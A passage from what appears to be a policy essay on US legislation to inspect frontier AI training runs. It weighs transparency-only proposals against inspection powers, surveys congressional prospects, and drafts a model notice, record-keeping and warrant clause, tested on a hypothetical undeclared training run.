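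For inspections, a federal minimum would place little burden on developers, because state officials cannot enter a data centre in another state. Workplace safety law offers a compromise, letting a state run its own inspection programme if it is at least as effective as the federal one.

### How much power to ask for

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft statute that relies on transparency and the common law, with a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. Such a narrow law would be easier to defend in court, because factual reports survive constitutional challenges more easily than searches. Fewer officials would hold trade secrets that could be stolen, and Congress would avoid writing today's immature verification tools into law.

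The argument for more power is that reports contain only what a company knows and chooses to include, as European officials found this autumn when they learned of some incidents from the press. If an agency needs a new statute to check a doubtful report, it may wait years. The Senate has already stalled on part of this question. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, relaying a report by Punchbowl, attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic and describes a divide over whether to require disclosure or give the Commerce Department lasting powers to seek injunctions.

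A sensible law could allow many kinds of access, but only in limited circumstances. Most developers would only ever have to file a short notice and keep their logs. Inspectors would need a judge's approval to enter against a company's wishes, and the agency would see only messages about a named run. This would burden honest companies less than a continuous audit of their whole safety programme, but it wouldn't show whether those programmes are any good. Congress could combine it with the FRONTIER Act's auditors, who are better placed to judge that.

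### Prospects

Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act before this session ends. House Democrats have since elected him to chair their caucus from January, but the bill is still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lau and colleagues report that chip export controls have a better route to passage in the annual defence bill, and that leaders of both parties in the House support them. A broad inspection power is unlikely to pass in the few remaining weeks because no bill with momentum contains one.

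From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. A new House caucus on AI safety, with co-chairs from both parties, could help find Republican votes. Trahan's revised bill would reportedly add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI that might take over their subjects, so an inspection bill could have to pass through several committees.

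### A clause for the running example

None of these proposals would clearly give the agency all three things it wants. The following clause would, in plain words:

1. Before anyone starts a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 operations, it must tell the agency where the run will take place, how many chips it will use, and when it will start and end. Further training of the same model counts toward the total. The duty applies whether or not the company will ever release the model.
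2. The company must keep job logs, regular checkpoints, and staff and agent messages about the run for three years, in storage that nobody can alter unnoticed. A cloud provider must keep its own usage records.
3. The agency may demand those records from the company, and usage records from its provider, if they are relevant to a named run. The recipient has three working days to object in court, and no fine accrues until a judge rules.
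4. Inspectors may enter a data centre with consent or a warrant. A judge may issue the warrant without notice to the company, on specific evidence of a breach or under a published schedule that applies to every large site. Inspectors may count chips, read meters, copy logs, question staff in private and re-run samples of the work on site.
5. The clause gives no power to intercept live messages or to read customers' prompts or legal advice.
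6. The Attorney General may sue for penalties of up to twice the cost of the run, and a jury decides whether the company broke the law. The company may not punish anyone who reports an undeclared run.

Suppose the developer starts its run after this clause takes effect and files no notice. On the tenth day, a contractor tells the agency that all 100,000 chips are working on one job. The agency finds no notice on file, subpoenas the power company's records and applies for a warrant. The missing notice is the violation the agency needs for the warrant. Inspectors could be on site by the fifteenth day, more than two weeks before the run reaches 10^26 operations. They would copy the logs and serve the demand for messages before they left.

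The developer might answer that it never meant the run to go that far. Its planning messages, which the law would already have required it to keep, should show whether that is true. If the run ended before the clause took effect, however, the developer had no duty to declare it, and the agency could obtain only the logs and messages the developer still had.
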